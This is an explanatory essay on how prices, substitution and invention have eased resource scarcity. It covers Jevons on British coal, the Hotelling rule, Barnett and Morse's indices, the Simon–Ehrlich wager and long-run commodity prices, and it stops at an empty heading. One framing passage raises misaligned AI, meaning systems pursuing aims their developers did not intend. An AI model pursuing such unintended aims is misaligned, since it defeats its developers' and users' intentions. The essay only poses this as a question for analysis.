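# How prices, substitution and invention relieved resource scarcity, and whether anything similar would correct AI risk

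## How a rising price can relieve a shortage

To economists, a material becomes scarcer when people have to give up more of other things to get a unit of it. Since Thomas Malthus wrote about food and population in 1798, forecasters have repeatedly warned that growing economies would run short of food, coal, metals or oil. Most of the forecasts about minerals and fuels have failed. Economists' usual explanation is that a shortage raises a material's price, which rewards anyone who uses less of it, finds more of it or invents a replacement. This is an example of corrective feedback, in which a growing problem strengthens the incentive to reduce it, though not every problem creates such an incentive.

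### Jevons and British coal

*The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons, is still the standard example of a depletion forecast. Britain at the time burned more coal than all other countries together, and its coal output was growing by about 3½% a year. At that rate, annual output would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million in 1961, and the total over 110 years would be roughly 100,000 million tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain held 83,000 million tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. The exact size of the stock hardly mattered, because with output growing that fast, 50% more coal would have added only about twelve years.

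Jevons forecast that coal would become expensive, not that it would run out; he called the mines "literally inexhaustible". Miners would have to go deeper, fuel would cost about twice as much once the average depth reached some 2,000 feet, and "perhaps within a lifetime" the cost would be high enough to end Britain's industrial lead. He considered the possible remedies and rejected each. He argued that more economical engines would make steam power cheaper and so increase the use of coal. He called importing coal a commercial "absurdity", since carrying even Britain's supply at the time would take about 1,200 ships the size of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He dismissed petroleum as "the Essence of Coal", scarcer and more expensive than coal itself, in a passage quoted in Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011), which compares his forecast with what happened.

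Jevons was close to right about mining costs. Resilience reports that between 1865 and 1913 the number of British coal miners rose from 315,000 to 1.13 million, while the coal each miner raised per hour fell from about 0.14 to 0.11 tons, because the seams got deeper and thinner and the owners were slow to bring in machines. British coal then lost its export markets to cheaper German coal. Output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019), well below the 467 million tons that Jevons's growth rate would have required by 1911. A royal commission that began work in 1866 had accepted most of his analysis but doubted that such growth could last, and growth did slow from the 1880s.

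He was wrong about what expensive coal would do to the country. Industry learned to use less of it. The economist H. W. Singer estimated that better use of fuel between 1924 and 1935 left industrial coal consumption 28% lower than it would otherwise have been. The navy changed to oil after the First World War, other users followed, and natural gas came later. Coal met more than 95% of Britain's energy demand in 1900 and almost half in 1970. Britain lost its place as the leading industrial power but stayed prosperous. It also imported coal, and since 2001 imports have exceeded its own output. *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), a chapter of DUKES, the government's digest of energy statistics, gives British output in 2025 as 120,000 tonnes and imports as 1.65 million, a third of them from Colombia. The digest's latest estimate is that 3,814 million tonnes of coal that would be economic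 to mine are still in the ground.

The price of coal does not explain all of this. Under the Dawes Plan, which set the terms of Germany's reparations after the First World War, France and Italy received free German coal, which took customers from British mines. The British government nationalised the industry in 1947 and subsidised it for years. Petroleum, the substitute that did most to defeat Jevons's forecast, was also on sale before coal became expensive. Jevons himself described a "most extensive" petroleum trade in the 1860s, when he could find no important recent rise in the price of coal. Expensive coal gave people a reason to switch to petroleum, but the shortage did not create the petroleum trade.

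### What people do when a material gets dearer

The relevant price is the real price, meaning the price adjusted for general inflation. If the price of coal doubles while wages and all other prices double too, nobody has a new reason to save coal.

*Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* (Krautkraemer 2005), a survey of the debate, lists the ways economies have responded when a real price rose. The simplest is to use less. Jevons knew that manufacturers wasted coal where it was cheap, and that some of the most economical engines in existence were in Cornwall, a county without coal mines. A manufacturer can spend more on equipment in order to spend less on fuel. Suppose a better engine costs £100 a year more in interest and upkeep and saves 200 tons of coal a year. It saves money only if coal costs more than £0.50 a ton.

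Jevons objected that saving fuel only leads people to burn more of it. This objection is strong when a better engine arrives and coal stays cheap, but much weaker when people buy the engine because coal has become expensive. If the price of coal doubles and the engine needs half as much, the fuel for a given amount of power costs the same as before, so nobody has a reason to use more power. Jevons also replied that foreign manufacturers could buy the same engines and would still have cheaper coal. That is a good argument about Britain's lead over its rivals, which was his real concern, but it has no bearing on whether the world runs short.

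Users can also switch to another material. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do so when relative prices change, and it can be high even between very different things. In the 1920s, Krautkraemer notes, about a quarter of US cropland grew feed for draft animals. The tractor freed that land to grow food for people, so farmers in effect substituted oil for land. Recycled scrap also competes with newly mined metal, and a higher price pays for collecting scrap that would otherwise go to waste.

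A higher price can also increase supply, partly by turning resources into reserves. Resources are all of a material thought to exist in the ground, including undiscovered and unprofitable deposits. Reserves are only the part that has been identified and could be extracted at a profit with today's prices and methods. Hull's 83,000 million tons, a count of everything down to a certain depth, is closer to a figure for resources, and the 3,814 million tonnes in DUKES is closer to one for reserves. When the price rises, some rock that was not worth digging becomes worth digging, so reserves grow without any new discovery. A higher price also pays for exploration. *Depletable Resources*, an annotated bibliography, includes a table in which world reserves of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, grow from 1,400 million tonnes in 1950 to 21,500 million in 1990, and those of copper from 100 million to 350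 million, although mining continued throughout. Those of tin fell from 6 million to 4.2 million. The table does not separate the effect of price from that of better methods or growing demand. Companies look for more ore when they expect to need it, and estimates for deposits already discovered tend to grow, so dividing today's reserves by today's yearly use does not give the date when a mineral will run out.

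Jevons granted that a high price makes thinner seams workable, but the high price was the harm he was warning about, and the thinner seams could only slow its rise. This seems right about poorer deposits. Ore that is profitable to mine at $100 but not at $60 can keep the price from going much above $100, and it cannot bring the price back to $60. Invention can, because a cheaper method remains available after the price has fallen. Economists call it induced innovation when relative prices steer inventors towards saving whatever has become expensive. How strongly prices do this is an empirical question, and Krautkraemer cautions that none of the responses to scarcity is automatic, because people have to undertake them deliberately and may fail.

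### The owner's choice and the Hotelling rule

If the price of a mineral rose only when digging became harder, the rise might come rather late. But the price has a second component, and that one depends on what owners expect. In the notation of textbooks,

price = marginal extraction cost + scarcity rent.

The marginal extraction cost is the cost of getting one more unit out of the ground. The scarcity rent, which Krautkraemer calls user cost, is the rest of the price, and it pays the owner for giving up a later sale. A farmer who sells this year's wheat can grow the same again next year, but a mine owner who sells a ton today has one less ton to sell later. Jevons wrote that "in a mine there is no reproduction", in a passage reprinted in *Quotes, data and comments*.

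The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how the rent should behave. Suppose a ton of ore sells for $40 and costs $30 to extract, so the rent is $10, and the interest rate is 4%. An owner who sells the ton now can bank the $10 and have $10.40 in a year. If owners expect next year's rent to be only $10.20, they rush to sell now. The extra ore lowers today's price and leaves less for next year, which raises the price expected then. If owners expect a rent of $11, they hold ore back, which raises today's price and lowers the price expected next year. Prices keep adjusting until the rent expected next year is 4% above today's.

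The same reasoning applies between any year and the next, so after *t* years

rent = starting rent × (1 + interest rate)^*t*.

Under the Hotelling rule, the scarcity rent of an exhaustible resource rises at the rate of interest. At 4% interest, a rent of $10 grows to about $71 in 50 years. People often state the rule for the price instead of the rent. *Hotelling's Theorem*, a short account, describes oil prices as rising at the rate of interest. That is exact only if extraction costs nothing. If extraction costs a steady $30, the price (extraction cost plus rent) rises from $40 to about $101 in 50 years, which is less than 2% a year.

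Under this rule, even owners who care only about profit will keep some of the ore for the future without being ordered to, because future buyers will pay them for it.

The rule doesn't determine the starting rent, which depends on how much ore there is and how high the rent can rise. A backstop technology, meaning a substitute available in very large amounts at a known, higher cost, limits that rise. Suppose a factory can make any quantity of synthetic ore for $70 a ton. No buyer will then pay more than $70 for natural ore, so the rent can never exceed $40. A rent of $10 growing at 4% a year reaches $40 in about 35 years. Owners will want to sell their last ton by then, because the rent will stop growing and they will earn nothing by waiting.

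If the cost of the synthetic version falls to $50, the rent can reach at most $20. A rent that starts at $10 would reach that limit in only 18 years, with much of the ore still unsold. Owners who foresee this compete to sell earlier, so the price of ore falls today, before anyone has bought a ton of the substitute. A backstop therefore limits how high the price can eventually rise and also lowers it in the years before that limit is reached.

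Hotelling's basic model assumes a stock of known size and no discoveries. Later economists relaxed these assumptions, and *Depletable Resources* summarizes some of their work. Robert Pindyck (1978) let owners explore for new reserves. When reserves are low, prices are high and exploration is profitable. The new reserves then lower the cost of extraction and weaken the reason to explore further, so the price can fall for a long time before it rises. M. A. Adelman (1990) argued that the total stock is irrelevant, because a deposit matters economically only if it will earn more than it costs to find and develop. Hossein Farzin (1984) pointed out that a higher interest rate makes owners less willing to wait, but also makes mines and exploration more expensive to finance, which can slow depletion.

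Observed prices have mostly not followed the Hotelling rule, but the assumptions behind it are still useful. A price can rise ahead of a shortage only if somebody controls the stock, can keep it for later and expects a reward for doing so. Those conditions fail under open access, where anyone may take from a resource and nobody can exclude others. Whoever leaves a unit for next year leaves it for a competitor, so waiting earns nothing, and the price includes the cost of taking the resource but no scarcity rent.

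### Four links in the chain

For a rising price to relieve a shortage, then, four things have to be true together.

1. Depletion raises a price that somebody pays. Buyers of British coal did pay more as the seams got deeper. Nobody sends a bill for a damaged river or a changed climate, and Krautkraemer concludes that technology has eased the scarcity of the materials people trade while many of the services of nature have become scarcer.

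2. The payer gains by responding. The manufacturer who buys a better engine keeps the money it saves. A fisherman who holds back in open water bears the whole cost of his restraint, and the fish go to other boats.

3. The response arrives before irreversible loss. Coal left in the ground keeps indefinitely, so it did little harm that Britain took most of a century to move to other fuels. An extinct species does not come back when its price goes up.

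4. The cost is not moved onto something unpriced. The technical term is externality: a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Irrigation is a good example. It allows 17% of the world's cropland to produce 40% of its crops, by Krautkraemer's figures, and so it has done a great deal against scarcity of food. Diverting rivers for it also shrank the Aral Sea in Central Asia, where 20 of the 24 species of fish disappeared.

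British coal fits the first three links well and the fourth badly. According to Our World in Data, coal kills more people per unit of energy through local air pollution than any other source. It also emits the most carbon dioxide. The price Jevons worried about didn't include these harms. If coal had stayed as cheap as he wished, Britain would presumably have burned more of it.

The cases that follow test these links. In oil, copper, cobalt and energy saving there was a response, though not always for the reason the theory gives. Fish and groundwater had markets but were still little conserved. For the ozone layer and the climate, no market supplied an incentive, so governments had to create one by law. The last case is misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It is not obvious what would play the part of the price there, or whether a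 growing danger would bring greater losses in advance to anyone able to reduce it.

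## Barnett and Morse's study of the United States, 1870–1957

The American economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse made the first systematic test of resource scarcity across everything a large economy takes from nature: crops, minerals, timber and fish. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), they concluded that natural resources did not become scarcer in the United States between 1870 and 1957.

The study grew out of officials' worries after the Second World War that the United States might not have enough raw materials for both a fast-growing economy and the Cold War. A President's Materials Policy Commission examined the question from 1950 to 1952. Resources for the Future, a research organisation founded in 1952 with Ford Foundation support, came partly out of that work and commissioned the study. A preliminary version, *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity* (Barnett,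 1961), collected alarmed statements from scientists, educators and officials. In a 1945 manual, for example, the State Department told diplomats that a country's industrial growth uses up the minerals on which its power rests. Barnett complained that everyone treated growing scarcity as a fact, so nobody had tested it. A finite resource is scarce only if people want enough of it, so Adam and Eve, he wrote, "lived in a resource-limited, but not a resource-scarce, world".

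Growth in demand made the period a hard test. By Krautkraemer's summary, the American population grew about fourfold, total annual output about twentyfold and the output of the extractive industries about sixfold. Farm output grew fourfold and the use of minerals fortyfold. The test was easier on supply, because the country was still opening up new resources well into the period. Barnett notes that settlers claimed more new land between 1900 and 1910 than in any other decade.

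### Two hypotheses and one index

Barnett and Morse based their measure of scarcity on the argument of David Ricardo, an early nineteenth-century English economist, that people farm the best land first. If miners also take the best ore first, each later ton needs more work, unless better methods make up the difference. The strong scarcity hypothesis is therefore that the labour and capital needed for a unit of extractive output rise over time.

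The index is the labour and capital an industry uses per unit of output, scaled so that a base year equals 100. Suppose that in 1929 a mine uses 1,000 days of labour, plus machinery that costs as much as another 500 days, to raise 1,500 tons. That is one day per ton, so the index is 100. In 1957 the mine uses 800 days of labour and machinery worth 610 days to raise 3,000 tons, which is 0.47 days per ton, so the index is 47.

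The strong hypothesis could fail because electricity and engines made almost all work more productive, which has little to do with resources. If mining gained from them but manufacturing gained more, a ton of ore would take less labour than before but cost more relative to other goods. The weak scarcity hypothesis, which covers this case, is that the cost or price of extractive goods rises relative to that of other goods. If the index for the rest of the economy fell from 100 to 68 while the mine's fell to 47, the mine's relative index would be 100 × 47 ÷ 68, or 69. That is below 100, so the weak hypothesis would fail too.

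As Barnett explained, this second test makes the large assumption that new technology, larger scale, changes in demand and everything else apart from resources affect extraction and the rest of the economy equally. A gap between the two measures scarcity only if that assumption holds.

### Falling costs, except for timber

The figures for the invented mine are the actual index values for American minerals. The table gives the main results as Krautkraemer reprints them, with the index set to 100 in 1929.

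| Cost per unit of output | 1870–1900 | 1910 | 1929 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour and capital** | | | | |
| Agriculture | 132 | 121 | 100 | 66 |
| Minerals | 211 | 185 | 100 | 47 |
| Rest of the economy | 136 | 115 | 100 | 68 |
| **Labour only** | | | | |
| Agriculture | 151 | 130 | 100 | 53 |
| Minerals | 285 | 195 | 100 | 45 |
| Sawlogs | 59 | 67 | 100 | 90 |
| Rest of the economy | 162 | 121 | 100 | 69 |

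The strong hypothesis failed badly for minerals and agriculture. The labour and capital needed per unit of output fell by more than three quarters for minerals and by half for agriculture. They also fell for commercial fishing, though boats can get better at catching fish even as fish become scarcer. The weak hypothesis also failed for minerals, but for agriculture the result depends on whether capital is counted. Relative to the rest of the economy, farming needed as much labour and capital per unit of output in 1957 as at the start of the period. If only labour is counted, it needed about a sixth less.

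Prices were less reassuring than costs. In Barnett's preliminary figures, the price of minerals relative to wholesale prices in general was about 50 percent higher in 1956 than in 1900, although miners' productivity had grown faster than that of the whole economy. He thought a change in how the industry was organised was a more plausible explanation than depletion, because the relative price rose in one step around the First World War and was level before and after. He also suspected that mines were buying more from other industries, which an index of their own labour would not count.

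Timber was the exception on every measure. Labour per sawlog rose by about half, almost all of it before 1920, while labour per unit of other goods fell, so the relative index rose from 36 to 130. The relative price of timber products quadrupled between 1870 and 1955, rising in every decade. The conservationist Gifford Pinchot had predicted the price rise early in the century, along with a "timber famine" that would hurt every household, ruin the building trades and make mining and railways far more expensive. Barnett concluded that Pinchot was right about the price but that the disaster never came. The economy kept growing even though American timber output peaked in 1907 and was no higher in the 1950s. Of the study's findings, this one best fits the account in which a rising price makes people economise, because buyers faced higher prices decade after decade and presumably switched to other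 materials or used less.

Minerals fit that account less well, because their costs fell through long periods when prices gave little new reason to economise. Barnett and Morse credited better methods of extracting and processing materials, and a shift from scarcer materials to more plentiful ones. They called the technological change "self-generating". On this view, invention in a modern economy is no longer a matter of luck, because each advance supplies knowledge and tools for the next. Induced innovation, by contrast, depends on prices. Either mechanism would be expected to produce a steady fall in costs, so the index cannot distinguish between them.

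Induced innovation would also make the weak test unreliable. Barnett partly acknowledged this when he listed invention under economic pressure among the influences he had ignored. If a threatened shortage of ore makes mining engineers more inventive than other engineers, the two parts of the economy no longer progress equally. The relative cost of ore may then stay flat, and the test will miss the scarcity that prompted the inventions.

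### The updates and the 1970s

In *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), edited by V. Kerry Smith, Barnett extended the figures to 1970 and added other countries, with much the same results. Labour per unit of farm and mineral output kept falling steeply, and labour and capital together fell more slowly. He still considered only timber a possible exception. In *Natural resource scarcity* (1980), Johnson, Bell and Bennett updated the unit costs for all four extractive industries and found that scarcity alone did not justify government action. In *Increasing resource scarcity* (1980), Johnson and Bennett compared the growth of unit costs before and after 1957 and found that for the most part scarcity was still decreasing.

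By then oil had become much more expensive. In *Are Minerals Costing More?*, Barnett, van Muiswinkel and Shechter (1981) examined real mineral prices in Western Europe from 1950 to 1979. Their overall price index fell until 1970 and jumped in 1974. Oil made up about 85% of the index by 1975, so the index mostly reflected the price of oil. Barnett and colleagues blamed OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, because Middle Eastern oil that cost less than $1 a barrel to find, develop and produce was selling for about $30. The fifteen or so other minerals they checked stayed level in price or became cheaper over the whole period, and only tin gave them much reason to suspect growing scarcity in the 1970s.

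Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, thought this gave too little weight to depletion. They fitted trends to American data for 1960–1980, allowing the slope to change in 1969 and the level to jump in 1974, after the oil embargo. The labour and capital needed to produce a unit of coal, or of oil and gas, fell through the 1960s and rose in the 1970s. The embargo raised the price of oil but had no significant effect on the cost of extracting it. Coal is their best evidence, since its unit cost began to rise before the embargo and increased by about 50% during the 1970s. They concluded that OPEC's actions had coincided with real scarcity, and that the cartel could not have had the same effect alone.

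It seems unlikely, however, that the United States was running out of coal, and Hall and Hall themselves mention its large reserves. Barnett had attributed earlier rises in energy prices partly to environmental and safety rules. Hall and Hall replied that his own estimate of pollution-control costs was much too small to explain the increase. Krautkraemer adds that market power could account for the rising costs. Most mineral and fuel prices began to fall again in the early 1980s. The decade is too short to overturn the earlier record, but it suggests that costs can rise for about ten years even in an economy with plenty of invention.

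### Does a falling cost mean less scarcity?

The measured trend depends partly on the dates chosen. Barnett's relative price of all extractive goods fell 13% from 1870 to 1900, rose 31% by 1929 and fell 2% by 1956. From 1905 to 1945 alone, it rose by about half. Barnett counted almost twenty short swings at least as large as the net change over the whole 86 years. A single trend line describes no part of the series well, and projecting one forward is risky. In *Measuring natural resource scarcity* (1978), V. Kerry Smith reviewed the method, extended the relative prices to 1973 and concluded that the evidence alone could not settle whether scarcity was increasing.

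Barnett and Morse also counted only labour and capital, leaving out fuel. Suppose the mine in the example burned fuel worth 100 days of labour in 1929 and 900 in 1957. With fuel included, its index falls to 72 instead of 47, because the mine replaced some workers with another extracted material. For minerals, the omission probably matters less to the original study than to its updates. Krautkraemer cites an estimate that mining output per unit of energy rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s, then fell to half its peak. Miners were therefore saving fuel as well as labour while their costs fell fastest. On farms, output per unit of energy declined from 1910 to 1973, so the index overstates the saving in agriculture throughout.

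The study also left out pollution. Hall and Hall argue that clean-air and mining laws made firms pay in the 1970s for environmental resources they had always used up, so part of the price increase was an existing cost that prices had not previously included. Barnett replied that the cost was small, since controlling pollution took about 2% of national output and raising that to 3% by 2000 would cut annual growth by less than 0.1%. His figures cover what firms spend on control, but not the damage that nobody pays to prevent.

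A deeper problem is that extraction cost reflects only conditions so far. In the earlier Hotelling example, where extraction costs stay level, the price of ore more than doubles in 50 years, while a unit-cost index would stay at 100 until the last ton. Hall and Hall therefore use different measures for different kinds of scarcity. Unit cost works when extraction becomes more expensive because the rate of output rises. When the total stock is limited, or when past extraction raises future costs, the measure must be a price that includes the future losses from extracting now. Johnson, Bell and Bennett defended unit cost on practical grounds, since the data are available and have fewer defects than the alternatives.

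Prices can also be a misleading sign of scarcity, as the economist William Vickrey pointed out in a comment printed with Barnett's paper. Suppose good ore costs $2 a unit to process and poor ore $4, and the good ore runs out when the product sells for $5. The last owner of good ore earns a rent of $3, and the first owner of poor ore earns $1. At 5% interest, the price has to rise by 15 cents a year just before the switch to poor ore, but by only 5 cents a year just after it. Vickrey assumes that owners have perfect foresight, which real owners lack, but his example shows that a slow price rise doesn't necessarily mean ore is plentiful. Direct estimates of the rent would help. According to Krautkraemer, most attempts to make them found that rents had fallen, though the value of standing Douglas fir between 1940 and 1970 was an important exception.

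Richard Norgaard, an economist at Berkeley, thought none of these indicators could answer the question. In *The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (1986), he pointed out that they all work only if owners are informed. Extraction costs reveal declining quality only if miners know which deposits are cheapest and take them first, and rents reveal the size of the remaining stock only if owners know that size. Norgaard wrote, "If they already knew this, we should simply ask them." If they don't know, their costs and prices may reflect their ignorance. In the published version, *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990), he added that one can't tell informed owners from uninformed ones without already knowing how scarce the resource is.

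His example was American oil. A 1944 study had found that drillers kept moving to new fields whose wells produced more than those in the old ones. The cost of a barrel could therefore fall without better technology, because the industry had not found the best oil first. Costs can fall this way only as long as there are better fields to find.

Norgaard also objected to the way Barnett and Morse treated substitution and trade. If aluminium can replace copper in wires, a test of whether electrical conductors are becoming scarce has to cover both metals. Likewise, imports can relieve scarcity in one country without showing whether the resource is becoming scarce worldwide. Barnett had anticipated the point about trade. He wrote that treating America's turn to imported minerals as proof of scarcity at home was like saying that teenagers mow lawns because adults can't. His later figures for other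 regions are a better answer, because they show that costs fell there too.

Norgaard's argument weakens the forecast people drew from the historical record more than it weakens the record itself. Whatever the mine owners knew, Americans used far less labour and capital to produce a ton of mineral in 1957 than in 1870, and that is what matters to someone asking whether scarcity had held the economy back. But the decline is weak evidence about the next century, because better methods, lucky discoveries or both could have caused it. Norgaard wanted economists to keep measuring costs, but to do so with geologists and students of technology. If costs fall while the ore gets poorer, better methods must be responsible. If the ore is getting richer, the industry may only have been finding deposits it had overlooked.

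## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and the long record of commodity prices

Barnett and Morse measured what it takes to produce raw materials, but the public argument about scarcity has been more about their prices. In its most famous episode, the American economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet in 1980 on whether $1,000 worth of five metals would become more expensive over ten years. The metals became cheaper, and people have cited Simon's win ever since as proof that invention keeps ahead of scarcity. But ten years is a short time in metal markets, and economists now have price series going back to the mid-nineteenth century.

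### The terms and the cheque

Ehrlich taught at Stanford and was famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Simon thought that people who face a shortage find a way around it, and that a larger population has more people who can find one. In *Social Science Quarterly* he offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control would "not rise in the long run". Ehrlich could choose any material and any date more than a year away. He and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the ten years from 29 September 1980.

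On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal, and ten years later the loser would pay the change in the basket's real value. In the copper example from Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Ehrlich would owe Simon $48 if the real price fell by 24%, and Simon would owe Ehrlich the same amount if it rose by 24%. Simon had the riskier side, because a price can rise by any amount but cannot fall by more than 100%.

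All five real prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. By Our World in Data's figures, tin and tungsten became more than 60% cheaper, copper around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. A basket with those price changes would have lost less than half its value even if the tin and tungsten had become worthless. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, puts the fall in the basket's price at more than 50%, as $576 out of $1,000 would suggest, but that is too high to fit these figures.

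The likely explanation is that the two men settled in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the basket had to be worth about $1,580 in 1990 to have kept its value. Subtracting $576 leaves about $1,000, so the basket's real price fell by about 36%. The metals together cost about the same in dollars in 1990 as in 1980, while most other things cost far more. Tin fell the most, from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound, so the original $200 worth, about 23 pounds, was worth $89 in 1990.

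The price of tin collapsed in 1985, when the International Tin Council ran out of money. Governments had been buying tin through the council to keep the price up, and the collapse had little to do with how much tin was in the ground. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009) lists other influences that can outweigh the effect of scarcity on prices over ten years, including the business cycle, political upheaval in producing countries and speculation.

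### Other decades and other baskets

Kiel and colleagues repeated the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him. He would also have won 59% of the 83 periods of 25 years. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the wager as a financial contract in which Simon had sold the basket of metals short, and ran many simulations of the prices. Ehrlich won 63% of the simulated bets, according to the summary in *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

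Our World in Data, by contrast, counted each metal separately for every decade since 1900 and found a roughly even split. Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether metals are counted separately or as a basket. Suppose one metal doubles in price over ten years and another halves. Counted separately, Simon and Ehrlich each win once. But $200 of the first metal becomes $400 and $200 of the second becomes $100, so a basket of both rises from $400 to $500 and Ehrlich wins. If prices are volatile but have no trend, whoever holds such a basket comes out ahead on average.

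The 98 periods also overlap. The bet for 1950–1960 and the bet for 1951–1961 share nine of their ten years, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Winning 61% of them is like getting six heads in ten coin tosses. Kiel and colleagues cite McClintick and Emmett's earlier count of separate decades, in which Simon won five out of ten by large margins. The re-runs are good evidence that Simon was lucky in his dates, but not that metals were getting scarcer.

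Emmett and Grabowski point out that Simon should have asked to bet on as many materials as possible, because any five can move against the general trend by chance. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, checked the bet against an index of 42 commodities and found that Simon would have won in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. China's industrialisation then raised prices. Copper and chromium were more expensive in both 2010 and 2024 than in 1980, as was nickel in 2010, but the index of all 42 was lower in both years.

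Simon lost a later bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years. The price rose, and Simon paid after one year. Timber was also the one clear exception in Barnett and Morse's figures.

### The offer Simon refused

Simon offered to repeat the metals bet for higher stakes. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied in 1995 with a different wager, on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. Their list included global temperature, atmospheric carbon dioxide, the area of tropical forest and the fish catch per person. Simon refused, saying it was as if he had offered to bet on athletes' performances and they wanted to bet on the condition of the track. If he had accepted, he would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends.

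Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and the argument over the wager resumed. Mongabay (2026) mentioned the loss alongside his failed forecasts of famine in an otherwise respectful notice, and Reason listed it among a lifetime of wrong predictions. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, written by a friend of thirty years, reports that Ehrlich later admitted he had known too little economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets bring commodity prices down. The friend argues that Ehrlich was still right about what mattered most, because clean air, biodiversity and a stable climate are public goods. Nobody buys or sells them, so no price rises as they deteriorate.

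This seems a fair reply to anyone who takes the wager as a verdict on environmental problems in general, since Ehrlich had picked five materials that have a market price. But the same article attributes the fall in metal prices mainly to technology, and one decade cannot show that, because better mining, the end of a boom and the failure of the tin cartel all pushed prices down.

### Real prices since 1900

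With a longer record, the result depends less on which dates are chosen. The economist David Jacks introduced what is now the broadest long record in *From Boom to Bust* (2013), and he has kept adding to it. The edition with data to 2023, *From boom to bust* (2024), covers 42 commodities, from oil and steel to cocoa and hides. Their combined price, adjusted for American consumer inflation, rose by 41% between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28% a year. All of that rise came after 1950, and the combined price has risen by 47% since then, or 0.53% a year. Kirchner's comparison uses a newer edition, with data to 2024, and he too describes the upward trend since 1950 as modest.

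The 41% depends heavily on how the commodities are weighted. Jacks weights them by the value of world production in 1975. In an early version with 32 commodities, Jacks also tried 2011 values, which made a large difference.

| Edition of the index | Year of weights | Change since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 commodities, to 2013 | 2011 | +245% | +178% | +39% |
| 32 commodities, to 2013 | 1975 | +166% | +118% | +11% |
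| 40 commodities, to 2015 (fitted trend) | 1975 | +23% | +34% | +6% |
| 42 commodities, to 2023 | 1975 | +41% | +47% | +16% |

An index weighted by value of production gives more weight to commodities that have become expensive, because value is price times quantity. Oil accounted for $3.16 trillion of the $8.72 trillion of production that Jacks counted for 2011. By his estimate, the long-run price of oil rose by 339% between 1900 and 2015, while that of wheat fell by 81%. An index that weights the two equally rises by 129%, but one that gives oil a fifth of the weight and wheat the rest rises by only 3%. Jacks considers the 2011 weights unsatisfactory because they give the most weight to whatever has gone up most. Equal weights are no better, since they make rye as important as oil. He calls the 1975 weights a rough compromise, partly because reliable figures for world production hardly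 exist before the 1960s.

The rows for 166% and the later figures all use 1975 weights, so weighting cannot explain the gap between them. The later editions include more commodities, and 2013 was still close to the top of a boom. The 2015 row also gives the change in a smoothed trend, which leaves out year-to-year swings. Because the same economist's results vary this much between editions, the overall result can't be stated much more precisely than "a modest rise".

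The differences between commodities are larger and easier to interpret. These are Jacks's estimates of the change in each one's long-run trend up to 2015.

| Commodity | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | +339% | +152% | +82% |
| Natural gas | +92% | +370% | +79% |
| Coal | +71% | +23% | −4% |
| Chromium | +60% | +173% | +49% |
| Tin | +8% | −28% | −32% |
| Copper | −29% | +7% | 0% |
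| Nickel | −50% | +15% | −8% |
| Aluminium | −90% | −57% | −47% |
| Wheat | −81% | −77% | −59% |
| Rubber | −95% | −63% | −44% |

Jacks distinguishes "commodities in the ground", whose combined price has risen, from "commodities to be grown", whose price has fallen. Energy accounts for most of the rise in the first group. Ehrlich mainly feared famine, but grains have become far cheaper since 1900. He would have lost a century-long bet on food by a wider margin than one on metals.

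Some of the rise in energy and gold prices came from the end of price controls. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, in effect set the world price of oil from the 1930s until 1973, and the US Treasury fixed the price of gold from 1934 to 1972. A comparison that starts in 1950 therefore measures the rise from controlled prices.

The choice of commodities also explains why economists long believed that raw materials were getting steadily cheaper. Cashin and McDermott (2002) found that real commodity prices had fallen by about 1% a year since the mid-nineteenth century, or almost two thirds over a hundred years. Jacks points out that their index contains only metals and crops such as cotton, rubber and sugar. It leaves out energy and weights each commodity by the value of world imports.

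### Inflation as a source of error

Economists calculate a real price by dividing the market price by a general price index, so any error in the index also affects the real price. A consumer price index tends to overstate inflation because it does not fully allow for improvements in the goods people buy. A car that costs twice as much as an earlier model may also be safer and last longer, so part of the increase is payment for a better car. A ton of copper does not improve in this way, so adjusting its price with an index that overstates inflation makes its real price appear to rise more slowly than it did.

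If the index overstated inflation by even half a percentage point a year, the true rise in Jacks's real prices since 1900 would be about 160%, not 41%, because the error compounds. Svedberg and Tilton (2006) corrected copper prices for this kind of bias in *The Real, Real Price of Nonrenewable Resources*, and the trend since 1870 changed from falling to rising. Jacks acknowledges the bias and reports that other American price indices give similar results, but those indices may have the same fault.

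It is less clear that the corrected figure is a better measure of scarcity. If manufacturers improve cars and telephones quickly, copper becomes more expensive relative to them even when it gets no harder to produce. Barnett's relative-cost test had the same problem. Comparing copper's price with wages would show whether it has become harder to afford, without any need to adjust for the quality of other goods. Real wages in rich countries have risen several-fold since 1900, so an hour's work buys more of most materials than it did then, including many whose real price has gone up.

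### Is there a trend at all?

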